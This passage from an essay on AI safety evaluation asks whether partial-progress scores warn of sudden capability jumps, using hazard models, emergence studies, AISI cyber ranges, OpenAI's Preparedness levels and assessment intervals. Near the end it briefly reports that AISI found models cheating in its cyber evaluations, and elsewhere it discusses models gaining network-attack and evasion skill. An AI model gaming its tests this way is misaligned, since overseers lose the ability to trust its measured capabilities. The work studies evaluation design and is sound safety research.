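p = exp(−Z · (t/s)^k)

where Z is the task's own difficulty, s is the AI model's ability, and k controls how fast failure grows with length. The 50% horizon grows in proportion to s. For a given task, the total hazard has to fall about 22-fold to take success from 10% to 90%, so the horizon has to grow by a factor of 22^(1/k). If attempts at the same task usually agree with each other, k is large and the crossing is narrow.

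Among the most capable models, the median value of 1/k was 0.39 in METR's first data release and 0.52 in its second. The horizon would then have to grow by a factor of 3.4 or 4.9, which takes about 7 to 10 months at Moss's pace. The mixed third of GPT-5's tasks gives a similar estimate. If difficulty follows a bell curve and the middle third of the tasks are partway through their crossings, one task's crossing is about a third as wide as the pooled curve on a logarithmic scale. With Zhao's slopes for GPT-5, the horizon then has to grow by a factor of 3.5 to 6, which takes 8 to 11 months.

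If effective compute grows 9x a year, the pace Anthropic used as an illustration, these estimates imply a crossing width of about 4x to 8x in effective compute. That is far less than 1,600-fold growth and close to the 7.2x width in the 32-step example, where the slope was chosen only to give round numbers.

These widths are rough estimates and could be too narrow. If a shared fault in the test set-up makes attempts launched together fail together, k will look too large. The widths also depend on the source of the human times. When Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed, the median 1/k across all 20 models in the second release was 0.78. At that value, the horizon would have to grow 11-fold, which takes about 15 months or 15x in effective compute. METR's tasks therefore suggest a typical crossing width between 4x and 15x in effective compute, though some individual tasks fall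 above or below that range.

### Whether failure gets likelier along the way

The low ratios in the first table could mean that a model gets less likely to fail the longer it works, or they could result from mixing easier and harder tasks. Ord noted the second explanation in a footnote to his original essay.

Zhao showed that if METR's curve gives a ratio of 0.25 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can reproduce the curve exactly, and so can a mixture of tasks with rising hazards. Claude Opus 4.6 has a ratio of 0.10, so its low ratio is not evidence that it becomes more reliable as it works through a task.

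The same problem affects comparisons with people. Ord noticed that human success fell off more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. This might mean that people are better at correcting their mistakes, or it might just reflect a mixture of stronger and weaker people.

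Zhao's values of 1/k for the most capable models are below one, so k is greater than one. Compounding errors can make the hazard rise within a task, as they did in Sinha and colleagues' running-total exercise, but they are not an obvious explanation for frontier models' results. Most frontier models now reason before answering, and models that did so did not show this effect. *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that Qwen3's accuracy was still fairly stable at turn 100 when it reasoned first.

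The alternative is that a task's difficulty for an AI model grows faster than the time a person needs to do it. A ten-hour task may be more than ten times as hard as a one-hour task because there is more to plan and keep track of. Zhao says METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations. The choice matters less for a developer watching one task, because a k above one narrows the crossing in Zhao's model under either explanation.

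### When the skill itself jumps

All of this assumes that ability improves smoothly and only the success rate jumps. If a model can also acquire the underlying skill suddenly, measuring each step separately will not give much warning either.

Progress does look smooth when ability is averaged over many tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimated a single ability score for each of 26 AI models, using methods developed for scoring exams. After rescaling, the scores were almost identical to METR's time horizons, which have grown roughly exponentially.

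They also showed that steady progress can look like a jump when a model reaches a group of tasks of similar difficulty. METR's tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI models, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Conversely, a score averaged over 228 tasks could hide a jump in one skill.

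Researchers have found such jumps in small models. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues trained models on an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which things can have which properties, such as that a man can walk but a telephone can't. Once a model had learned both, its performance on several narrower tasks suddenly began to improve at the same time.

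The researchers compare this to percolation, the process by which scattered links in a network join up. Links added at random connect only small clusters at first, but past a certain density, most of the network quickly becomes one large cluster. In the language, the links are between things and their properties, and a model that has seen enough of them can work out combinations it has never seen. This theory predicted how the point of sudden improvement would shift when the researchers changed the structure of the language. That is encouraging for forecasters, but the prediction required knowing exactly what structure the model had to learn, and nobody has such a description of the skills behind a network attack.

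Lubana and colleagues also question whether partial credit reveals smooth progress. The answer to 10 + 11 is 21, and the digit-by-digit scoring of Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rates 22 and 11 as equally wrong because each has one digit off by one. But 22 is nearly right, while 11 suggests that the model hasn't added the numbers at all, so a score that treats them equally can rise smoothly without measuring progress toward the skill.

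Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2024), in *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, found jumps in the training loss, which has no pass mark. Each of their test images contained two digits and two pictures of clothing. The model had to compare the digits to know which picture to classify, but training rewarded only the final classification. Models soon learned to recognise clothing but guessed which picture to classify, and made no further progress for hundreds of passes through the data. Then some suddenly learned to compare the digits. Others, trained the same way from a different random starting point, still had not after 1,000 passes.

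The researchers traced the delay to the softmax function, which transformers (the type of neural network behind language models) use to decide which parts of the input to attend to. The function made the training signal for the missing step too weak. When the researchers adjusted it, models learned the step sooner and more reliably. So a change in training method can make a jump happen earlier than a forecast based on models trained the old way would predict.

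The starting point also matters in language models. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues found that models of the same size can fall into two groups, one with a skill and one without it, depending on the random seed that sets their starting point. As models get bigger, the share with the skill grows gradually, but a particular series of models may improve suddenly when one lands in the successful group. The same pattern appeared when the researchers measured loss instead of right answers. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) confirmed the randomness within training, using ten random starting points for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The jumps came when a model learned the attention patterns that a task depended on.

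This is a problem for a developer who can afford only one large training run. Suppose that 30% of runs at a given size acquire a skill, and that models with the skill succeed 95% of the time while the others succeed 1% of the time. The average success rate is 29%, but no individual model has a rate close to that. If the share of runs that acquire the skill rises to 70% at the next size, and the two runs are independent, there is a 49% chance that the smaller model lacks the skill and the larger one has it. In that case, running more tests on the smaller model would not help, because the developer would only get a more precise estimate of its 1% success rate.

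Training several small models with different random seeds could give early warning. Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues found that the split into two groups can appear at sizes well below the one at which most runs succeed. A developer might therefore see a surprising skill in one small model and learn that larger ones could have it too. This depends on red-line skills appearing in models cheap enough to train several times, which seems unlikely for a long network attack. It is also unclear how much these results apply to frontier models, which are far larger and learn from far more varied data. If an attack uses dozens of skills, the jumps in individual skills might average out, or the attack might fail until the model gains the last skill.

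### Testing one task at many checkpoints

METR compares released models that differ in size, data and fine-tuning all at once. When success on a task goes from 0% to 100% between two releases, its measurements can't show whether the underlying skill rose steadily or jumped.

A developer could measure how steep the crossing is by testing checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. Eight checkpoints, each with 1.5x the effective compute of the one before, would span a 17-fold increase. A 4x crossing would contain three or four of them, and a 15x crossing would contain six or seven. With 50 attempts at each checkpoint, the margin of error would be at most about 14 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish the two. At Anthropic's figure of about $1,000 per attempt, the test would cost about $400,000 per task, plus the cost of fine-tuning each checkpoint to use tools.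 The developer would need to test several tasks, because they may behave differently.

The test should also score each step separately. If success on the steps rises steadily while success on the whole task rises sharply, the need to complete many steps in a row is enough to explain the crossing. If success on a single step rises sharply between neighbouring checkpoints, the skill itself has jumped. Running the attempts in separate batches would reduce the risk that a shared fault makes the results look more consistent than they are.

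Ruiqi Zhao also suggests testing the same task at several lengths, by having the model do only the first part, then progressively longer parts. That would show whether failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, and planting errors in the task would show how well the model recovers. The developer could also repeat the test on smaller models trained from different seeds, to see whether the crossing comes at the same point each time. Outside evaluators can design all of these tests, but for the most capable models they would need checkpoints from the developer.

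## Whether partial progress gave warning before real crossings

AISI has come close to running that kind of test. It tests successive models on the same simulated networks, called ranges, and in the spring of 2026 it tested two checkpoints of one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Over the year, models finished three ranges that an earlier model or checkpoint had failed to finish. For one of them, AISI published how many steps the best failing model had completed, so we can check whether the step count gave warning.

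### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI deliberately built an attack route into the network and gave the models access to the network at the start. Nobody actively defends the network, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off alarms.

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, and never reached the end. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, averaged 22 steps and reached the end in three of its ten runs. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview reached the end in six of ten runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

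The completions alone are weak evidence. A model with a true success rate of 26% has a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were equally good, Mythos Preview would still have achieved all three completions about one time in ten. The step counts are more informative because a run can score anything from 0 to 32.

Under the equal-step model from the earlier 32-step example, an average of 16 steps means the AI gets past each step 95.3% of the time, and an average of 22 means 97.6%.

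| Model | Average steps | Completion rate if all steps were equal | Completions observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 of 32 | 46% | 3 of 10 |

The equal-step model overestimates completions here, predicting about seven in the 20 runs when there were three. If the steps were equal, a shortfall at least that large would happen about 5% of the time.

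The failed runs also got further than predicted. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failures averaged nearly 18 steps each, against a predicted 13 or 14. Opus 4.6's failures averaged 16 steps, against a predicted 12. The most likely explanation is that some steps in the second half are harder than the rest, so many runs stop just before them. This is a guess, because the averages come from only 20 runs, but AISI could check it by publishing where each run stopped.

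Even so, the step count gave useful warning. An observer with only Opus 4.6's results could have calculated that a model averaging 16 steps should already finish about one run in five. After seeing no completions in ten runs, the observer might have lowered that estimate, but would still have expected a somewhat better model to finish occasionally. The pass-fail results alone gave no reason to expect this.

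If the 22% rate from the step count is used as a forecast for the next model, with no allowance for improvement, the chance of the actual result, exactly three completions in ten, is also 22%. A standard way to estimate a rate from pass-fail results alone is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which turns no successes in ten into 1 in 12. At that rate, the chance of exactly three completions in ten is about 4%. The step-count forecast therefore gave the actual result nearly six times the probability that the pass-fail forecast did.

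Predicting when the crossing would come was harder. The per-step hazard implied by the averages halved between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but an observer would have had to know the size of that drop in advance to predict the crossing. Another halving would raise the predicted completion rate from 46% to 68%, and the newer checkpoint completed six of ten runs. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because two models that each had a 50% chance of finishing a run would still differ by three or more completions about 26% of the time, given ten runs each.

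### Cooling Tower

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. Mythos Preview could not finish it in April. The model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. A few weeks later, the newer checkpoint became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of its ten attempts.

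Partial progress was a poor guide in this case. The first checkpoint got stuck in the IT sections, so its score gave little evidence about how it would do on the industrial ones. The obstacle was an IT skill of a kind that was improving quickly on The Last Ones, so observers still had reason to expect the model to get past it soon, but not to expect it to finish.

AISI could have learned more by starting some attempts beyond the point where others got stuck. If the April checkpoint had finished the industrial sections from there, AISI would have known that only one obstacle remained.

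The crossing also happened between two versions of a model with the same name. AISI pointed out that later iterations of a model can change estimates of what the most capable systems can do, even without a new release. Evaluators who test each model only once, when its developer announces it, would have recorded Cooling Tower as unsolved until they tested the next model.

### Zero Energy

AISI designed Zero Energy to be much harder. It spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build a simulated network for a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. The network has automated protection on its machines and follows many standard defensive practices. AISI did not plant an attack route in it. Help Net Security reports that the models were given only a goal, which was to gain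 administrative control of the research part of the network.

GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra reached it in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models got through the first time AISI tested them. AISI also repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during the year, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

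AISI had no partial-progress scores for Zero Energy when it made this failed prediction, because the models tested in this round were the first to attempt the range. It could judge the difficulty only from the range's design and from results on easier ranges, so the failed prediction isn't evidence against partial-progress scores.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs would settle whether partial progress gave warning here. If Sol regularly got most of the way, a partial-progress score would have shown that the next model might finish, but if it got nowhere, the score would have been no better than the pass-fail result. Neither Thesis9 nor Help Net Security reports how many attempts Sol made or how far they got. Measuring progress is also harder on this range than on The Last Ones, because a network without a planted route has no fixed list of steps to count.

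A moderate improvement could have produced the jump from no successes to 100%. Suppose that Sol also had 12 attempts. Its true success rate could then have been as high as 22%, and GPT-6 Astra's as low as 76%, using 95% limits for each. Going from 22% to 76% takes about a 3x increase in effective compute on a 32-step task with a crossing width of 16x per step, and a 4.6x increase on a one-step task of that width. The results therefore fit an ordinary step between model generations, but they fit a much larger one equally well.

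Sol may also have been closer to succeeding than it appears from its record. Thesis9 reports AISI's caveat that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Speed can vary widely between models. GPT-6 Astra's median solve took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so GPT-6.2 Astra was about 2.8 times as fast. If Sol were slower than GPT-6 Astra by the same factor, it would have needed about 118 hours. With a shorter time limit, a model that was capable but slow would have scored the same as one that could not solve the task at all.

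### How much the Zero Energy result can bear

The misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. They still had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* adds that AISI's review missed the error. AISI made its prediction about the range as designed, but the models faced an easier version, which may explain part of the forecasting error.

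The error explains less about the difference between the models, provided Sol had the same head start, because Sol failed on the same network that both Astra models took over. But if breaking in from outside is the hardest step, no model has yet shown that it can do the whole task. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

Switching off the models' safeguards is reasonable in a test of what they can do, but it means the success rates don't apply to ordinary users. The network had no security team to notice and respond to an attack. It was small, had no cloud services or real users, and lacked one of Windows' built-in protections, which had not worked well with the simulation software. Its security updates dated from before September 2026.

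Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

### Other tests of the same two models

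The security firm Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on three sets of tasks, so the results show how broader measures changed while Zero Energy went from unsolved to solved. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber as challenges on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. CyScenarioBench consists of long, multi-stage operations, and the Atomic Challenges cover narrower skills.

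| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Growth in odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 15% | 38% | 3.5x |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% | 10x |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4x |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1x |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% | none |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 3.9x |
| Atomic: network attack | 94% | 100% | not defined |
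| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% | not defined |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% | about 1x |

Sol's scores alone would have been a warning. It already scored close to the maximum on separate network-attack skills and finished about a quarter of its attempts at multi-stage operations. A model with that profile could plausibly be one generation away from reliable success on a long task. On a 32-step task, a model that got each step right 94% of the time would finish 14% of its attempts. The Atomic tasks aren't the steps of Zero Energy, so this calculation illustrates the danger but doesn't predict the result.

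But the warning was vague. Sol scored about the same on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, so Irregular's difficulty ratings would not have helped predict which challenges GPT-6 Astra would solve next. Astra then failed every Elite challenge, and Irregular concluded that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI later found that Astra could take over a network that AISI describes as hardened. The two organisations may mean different things by "hardened", and the head start on Zero Energy may explain some of the disagreement. Still, a developer relying on Irregular's conclusion would probably have expected Astra to fail against AISI's network.

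Evasion scores, however, barely changed between the two models, unlike every other score in the table except those for the unsolved Elite challenges. An attack that needed three successful evasions in a row, at 52% each, would get through only 14% of the time. On a closely watched network, evasion could therefore be the hard step that holds back the whole attack. Partial-progress scores on Zero Energy wouldn't reveal this, because the task had no security team to evade and so left out most of that step.

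### Trends that ran behind

AISI also tracks a smoother measure, the time horizon on a set of narrow cyber tasks, at an 80% success rate and a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, which stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether their results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

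A forecaster who used the trend to predict when a model would complete The Last Ones would have picked a date much too late. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human 20 hours. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the horizon would reach that length in early 2028, but Mythos Preview finished three runs in April 2026.

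Part of this error comes from comparing an 80% success rate with a 30% one. If the hazard is constant, a model's 30% horizon is 5.4 times as long as its 80% horizon, which brings the forecast forward to about March 2027, still almost a year late. Mythos Preview could also use 40 times as many tokens on the range as AISI allows on the narrow tasks, and it was ahead of the trend even under the lower limit. Using the trend to forecast results on a particular range therefore required adjusting for both success rate and token budget, and there was no agreed way to adjust for the budget.

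By the time of the Zero Energy tests, the narrow tasks could also no longer distinguish well between the strongest models. The longest task takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time within the token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the limit. People have timed just over a third of the tasks, and experts estimated the times for the rest.

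More general measures gave even less warning. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, stayed on its existing trend in 2026. Someone watching only that index would have had no reason to expect an unusual result from GPT-6 Astra on a cyber range. As with METR's averages, quick crossings on single tasks did not show up in the smooth overall trend.

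### From High to Critical

OpenAI gave one useful warning based on graded scores. GPT-5 solved 27% of a set of capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% in November. In December the company warned that coming models might reach the High cyber level in its Preparedness Framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Two months later, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first launch it treated as being at that level.

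The warning came in time, but the score it was based on had risen abruptly, with the odds of success growing more than eightfold in three months. A company testing twice a year could easily have missed the rise until it was over.

OpenAI gave much less notice of the next level, Critical. *GPT-5.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement introducing the GPT-5.6 models, which said they were a meaningful step up in cybersecurity but did not reach Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it confirmed that rating. The public therefore had less than four weeks' warning, although the move from High to Critical took about seven months.

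These dates depend on when OpenAI chose to apply each level as well as on what the models could do. OpenAI applied the High level to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution, so that model may have been below the High threshold, in which case the real gap between the two crossings was shorter than seven months. AISI's outside test results, which Constantin says support the Critical rating for both Astra models, appeared three months after OpenAI gave the first one that rating.

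### A case where small gains did not add up

In each of the cyber cases, models eventually finished the task. Cases where partial progress rose but no crossing followed are just as important for judging whether it is a good warning. The best available example is a laboratory trial published in 2026, in which Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a sequence of biology tasks either with help from AI models or with only the internet.

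The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Yet only 5.2% of them (four people) completed the full sequence, compared with 6.6% (five people) of those without AI.

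If the gains had multiplied, a 1.4-fold gain on each of three tasks in a row would have made finishing 2.7 times as likely. From a baseline of 6.6%, about 14 people in the AI group would have finished instead of four.

One explanation is that AI help produced little gain per task to multiply. The 95% interval for the 1.4 figure runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the help might have made no difference or even hindered people. AI may also have helped mostly with the easier tasks, or helped people who would still fail at a later stage. In either case, the average gain per task would overstate the gain on the whole sequence, much as the average step count on The Last Ones overstated the completion rate.

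The trial used models from mid-2025 and measured what people could do with help, whereas the cyber ranges measured models working alone. So it can't show whether the small gains were a false alarm or an early sign of a crossing that has since happened with newer models. Repeating the trial with current models could distinguish the two. If the gain per task has grown and the completion rate is still flat, developers should put much less weight on partial progress in this field.

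### Forecasts made before the test

Almost all the evidence on whether partial progress gave warning in these cases comes from hindsight. Looking back, evaluators can easily read an average of 16 steps as a sign that a completion was near, and forget the tests where no completion followed a similar score. They could settle whether partial progress gives warning by registering their forecasts before they test the next model.

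AISI is well placed to do this. It has built a series of ranges harder than The Last Ones and intends to test models from other companies on Zero Energy. For a range that current models fail, it could publish how far each attempt got and how long that took. Forecasters would then use these results to give a probability for each possible number of completions by the next model, along with the formula they used. On a range with no planted route, AISI could score progress by which parts of the network the model controls, regardless of how it gained control.

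Those forecasts need to be compared with others, such as one that uses only the pass-fail record and one that extends a general trend like AISI's time horizon. After the test, the best forecast is the one that gave the highest probability to what happened. On The Last Ones, the step-count forecast gave the result nearly six times the probability that the pass-fail forecast did. Three independent crossings with the same ratio would favour the step count by about 200 to 1, so finding out which forecast is better wouldn't require decades of data.

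More attempts would make each comparison more informative. Fifty failures in a row would put an upper limit of about 6% on the true success rate, compared with 26% for ten failures. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost of $429 per solve, 50 runs would cost a little over $21,000 in model usage, though failed runs that use the whole budget might cost more.

Someone would also have to read the records of the runs to check for cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches a milestone through a flaw in the test set-up may score well without having the skill, and a forecast based on that score would predict a crossing too early. The forecasters should also commit in advance to publishing every result, including those for ranges where one model gets most of the way through and its successor still fails.

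## How close together assessments must be

Assessments must be close enough together that the developer can put stronger safeguards in place before a model passes the red line. If a model reaches the alarm level the day after an assessment, nobody finds out until the next one, when effective compute has grown by a full interval. Compute keeps growing while the developer runs the tests, argues about the results and puts the safeguards in place.

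Write r for the interval, g for the growth during testing and response, and b for the safety buffer, each as a multiple of effective compute. The developer is safe in the worst case only if

r · g ≤ b.

On a logarithmic scale multiplying becomes adding, so the interval plus the growth during the response has to fit inside the buffer.

Much of the dispute between the three views is about the terms in this rule. People who think the crossing can be foreseen would set the alarm on a smooth score, well before the red line, so they expect b to be large. People who think the jump is real expect b to be small whenever the alarm depends on finished tasks. The third view is that better tools and bigger inference budgets can use up the buffer without changing r, because r measures only compute.

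In its 2023 protocol, Anthropic chose r = 4 and b = 6, which leaves 1.5x for g. If effective compute grows 9x a year, the rate Anthropic later used as an illustration, it grows 1.5x in about 67 days. Pausing training when the alarm goes off stops most of the growth, but outsiders can still build better tools for models already in use.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is one real example of a response time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level 25 days after OpenAI first said it could not rule that level out, and the release followed within days. At 9x a year, capability would grow by a factor of about 1.2 in 25 days. Actual growth was probably lower, because eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* reports that a "significant number" of workloads stayed paused until they could meet stricter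 security requirements. A company that had to develop its safeguards from scratch would need longer.

Maintenance engineers use almost the same rule. They call the time between the first detectable sign of a fault and the failure itself the P-F interval, and they must inspect at shorter intervals than that. According to Reliabilityweb, the conventional choice is half the P-F interval, which leaves at least the other half for repairs. On a logarithmic scale, half of a 6x buffer is √6, or about 2.45x, so by this convention Anthropic's 4x interval was too long. The method also requires the P-F interval to be reasonably consistent, and hardly anyone has measured the equivalent distance for AI models even once.

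### What a margin in success rate is worth

A developer sets the buffer indirectly, by choosing a test result as the alarm. The size of the buffer in effective compute then depends on how steeply test results rise with compute between the alarm and the danger threshold.

For a one-step task with the alarm at a 10% success rate and the red line at 50%, the buffer is the square root of the crossing width. The same margin of 40 percentage points therefore gives a buffer of 16x when the width is 256x, 4x when it is 16x, and only 2x when it is 4x.

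Under the ten-try rule in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), a model that succeeds on about 6.7% of tries has an even chance of passing a task. On a 32-step task, that success rate requires 91.9% reliability at each step, while a red line at 50% success requires 97.9%. To get from the first level to the second, the odds of success at each step must grow about fourfold. This takes 2.4x as much effective compute if a single step has a crossing width of 16x, and 5.8x as much if the width is 256x.

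The table compares the ten-try rule with an alarm based on reliability per step, which goes off when the model gets 80% of steps right. Both slopes are assumptions, chosen for round numbers.

| Alarm | Red line | Buffer if a step's width is 16x | Buffer if a step's width is 256x |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success in ten tries | 50% success | 2.4x | 5.8x |
| 80% success per step | 50% success | 4.6x | 22x |
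| One success in ten tries | 10% success | 1.1x | 1.2x |
| 80% success per step | 10% success | 2.1x | 4.6x |

Suppose the developer uses the ten-try rule with assessments at every 4x, and the alarm level is equally likely to fall anywhere between two of them. In the steeper case, about 37% of the time the next assessment comes after the model has passed the red line. In the gentler case, the next assessment always comes before the red line, with at least 1.4x to spare.

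The buffer is smaller in the bottom half of the table. Gekker and colleagues work through an example in which the dangerous level is a 10% attack success rate, a sensible red line if attackers can try again. At that level, the ten-try rule gives almost no buffer at either slope.

### Was the buffer really 6x?

The ten-try rule provides a 6x buffer before a red line at 50% success only if the crossing width is about 20x for a one-step task, or about 55x for a 32-step task as a whole. Typical widths, roughly estimated from METR's data, are between 4x and 15x. At those widths, the buffer is 2.3x to 5.1x on a one-step task and 1.9x to 3.4x on a 32-step task.

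So the buffer was probably smaller than 6x, if Anthropic's tasks behaved like METR's and 50% success on them was the real red line. The second condition is doubtful, because Anthropic described its tasks as simpler precursors to a model replicating on its own. If the real danger required much more capability than these tasks did, the true buffer was larger, but nobody could tell from the test how much larger.

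Past examples give some support for a 4x interval. Shah and colleagues describe two cases in which a model went from chance to above 90% on a task in one round of scaling, and in both, training compute had grown by about ten times or more. Assessments at every 4x increase in training compute would have included at least one model in between. That model might not have shown any improvement, but the developer would have had a chance to see it if it did.

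### What a run of failures rules out

The chance of triggering the alarm rises gradually with a model's success rate, though so far we have treated the alarm as a sharp line. The ten-try test reaches a 90% chance of catching a model only when the model's success rate is about 21%. At that point, the red line on the steeper 32-step task is only 1.7x away.

A developer can turn this around and ask how good a model could be if it has just failed every attempt. Setting the chance of n straight failures, (1 − p)^n, equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate,

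p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n when n is large. For ten failures the bound is 26%, and for 100 it is 3%. As *Physical AI* (2026) notes, 20 failures still allow a rate of 13.9%. The usual error bar, based on the central limit theorem, would have zero width after any number of straight failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against that method for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. Doctors have the same problem with complications that they have not yet seen. Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned them in 1983 that seeing no events doesn't mean there is no risk, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts.

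The upper bound on the success rate also gives a lower bound on the distance to the red line. The next table lists these lower bounds for the 32-step task, with a step width of 16x and a red line at 50%. It also shows how many assessments a year the developer would need at a growth rate of 9x, allowing one month for testing and response.

| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate | Least distance to the red line | Assessments needed a year | Attempts a year |
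|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1.5x | 9.0 | 90 |
| 20 | 14% | 2.0x | 4.5 | 90 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 2.5x | 3.0 | 151 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 2.9x | 2.5 | 252 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 4.0x | 1.8 | 1,816 |

Going from 10 attempts to 20 at each assessment halves the number of assessments without adding any attempts over the year. This is clearly worthwhile, because every assessment also takes staff time. If each takes a month, nine a year would leave the team three months for everything else. Going from 20 to 50 is probably still worthwhile. It saves one or two assessments a year but adds about 60 attempts per task, which would cost about $60,000 at Anthropic's figure of $1,000 per attempt.

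After that, extra attempts help very little. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts saves less than one assessment a year and costs over $1.5 million per task. Even 1,000 straight failures only just justify a 4x interval, with no margin left for the response. On a one-step task of the same width, 30 failures would be enough.

Adding attempts therefore helps more than adding assessments when the developer currently makes only ten or so attempts, or when the task has few steps. On a long all-or-nothing task, a developer that already makes 50 to 100 attempts would do better to test more often or to measure something other than finished tasks.

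*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) explains why failures give a developer so little evidence when success is rare. A result is evidence only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under another. The paper compares a harm rate of 0.1% with one of 0.05% on a test of 520 prompts. Seeing no harm is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, and a ratio of 1 would be no evidence.

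The same calculation works for the 32-step task. Suppose the developer wants to know whether its model is one 4x interval away from finishing most attempts, with a 1% success rate, or two intervals away, with a rate near zero. Ten failures are 0.90 times as likely from the closer model as from the farther one, so they barely help distinguish the two. It would take about 300 failures to make the closer model 20 times less plausible. Counting completed steps can distinguish them much faster. The closer model gets 87% of steps right and the farther one gets 42%, so a single run that completes the first six steps is about 79 times as likely from the closer model.

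All of this assumes that the attempts are independent. If a fault in the test set-up blocks every attempt, a thousand failures provide no more evidence than one failure.

### Lags that come from weak tests

Even a well-timed assessment can miss a capability that an AI system has. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem mathematically. It places dangers on a single scale from 0 to 10 and gives the tests a sensitivity at each level, which is the rate at which they detect a danger that the system really has. The system's estimated danger level is that of the most severe danger any test detects. The model assumes no false positives, so tests never detect a danger above the system's true level.

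If the sensitivity is a constant c, the chance that testers have still missed the crossing when the system is a distance x past the threshold is

e^(−c·x).

Bova and colleagues set the threshold at 5 and let the danger rise by 1 in each time step. With the more sensitive tests, testers notice the crossing an average of 0.5 steps late. With tests a quarter as sensitive, they notice it an average of 1.5 steps late and have a little under a 10% chance of never noticing it.

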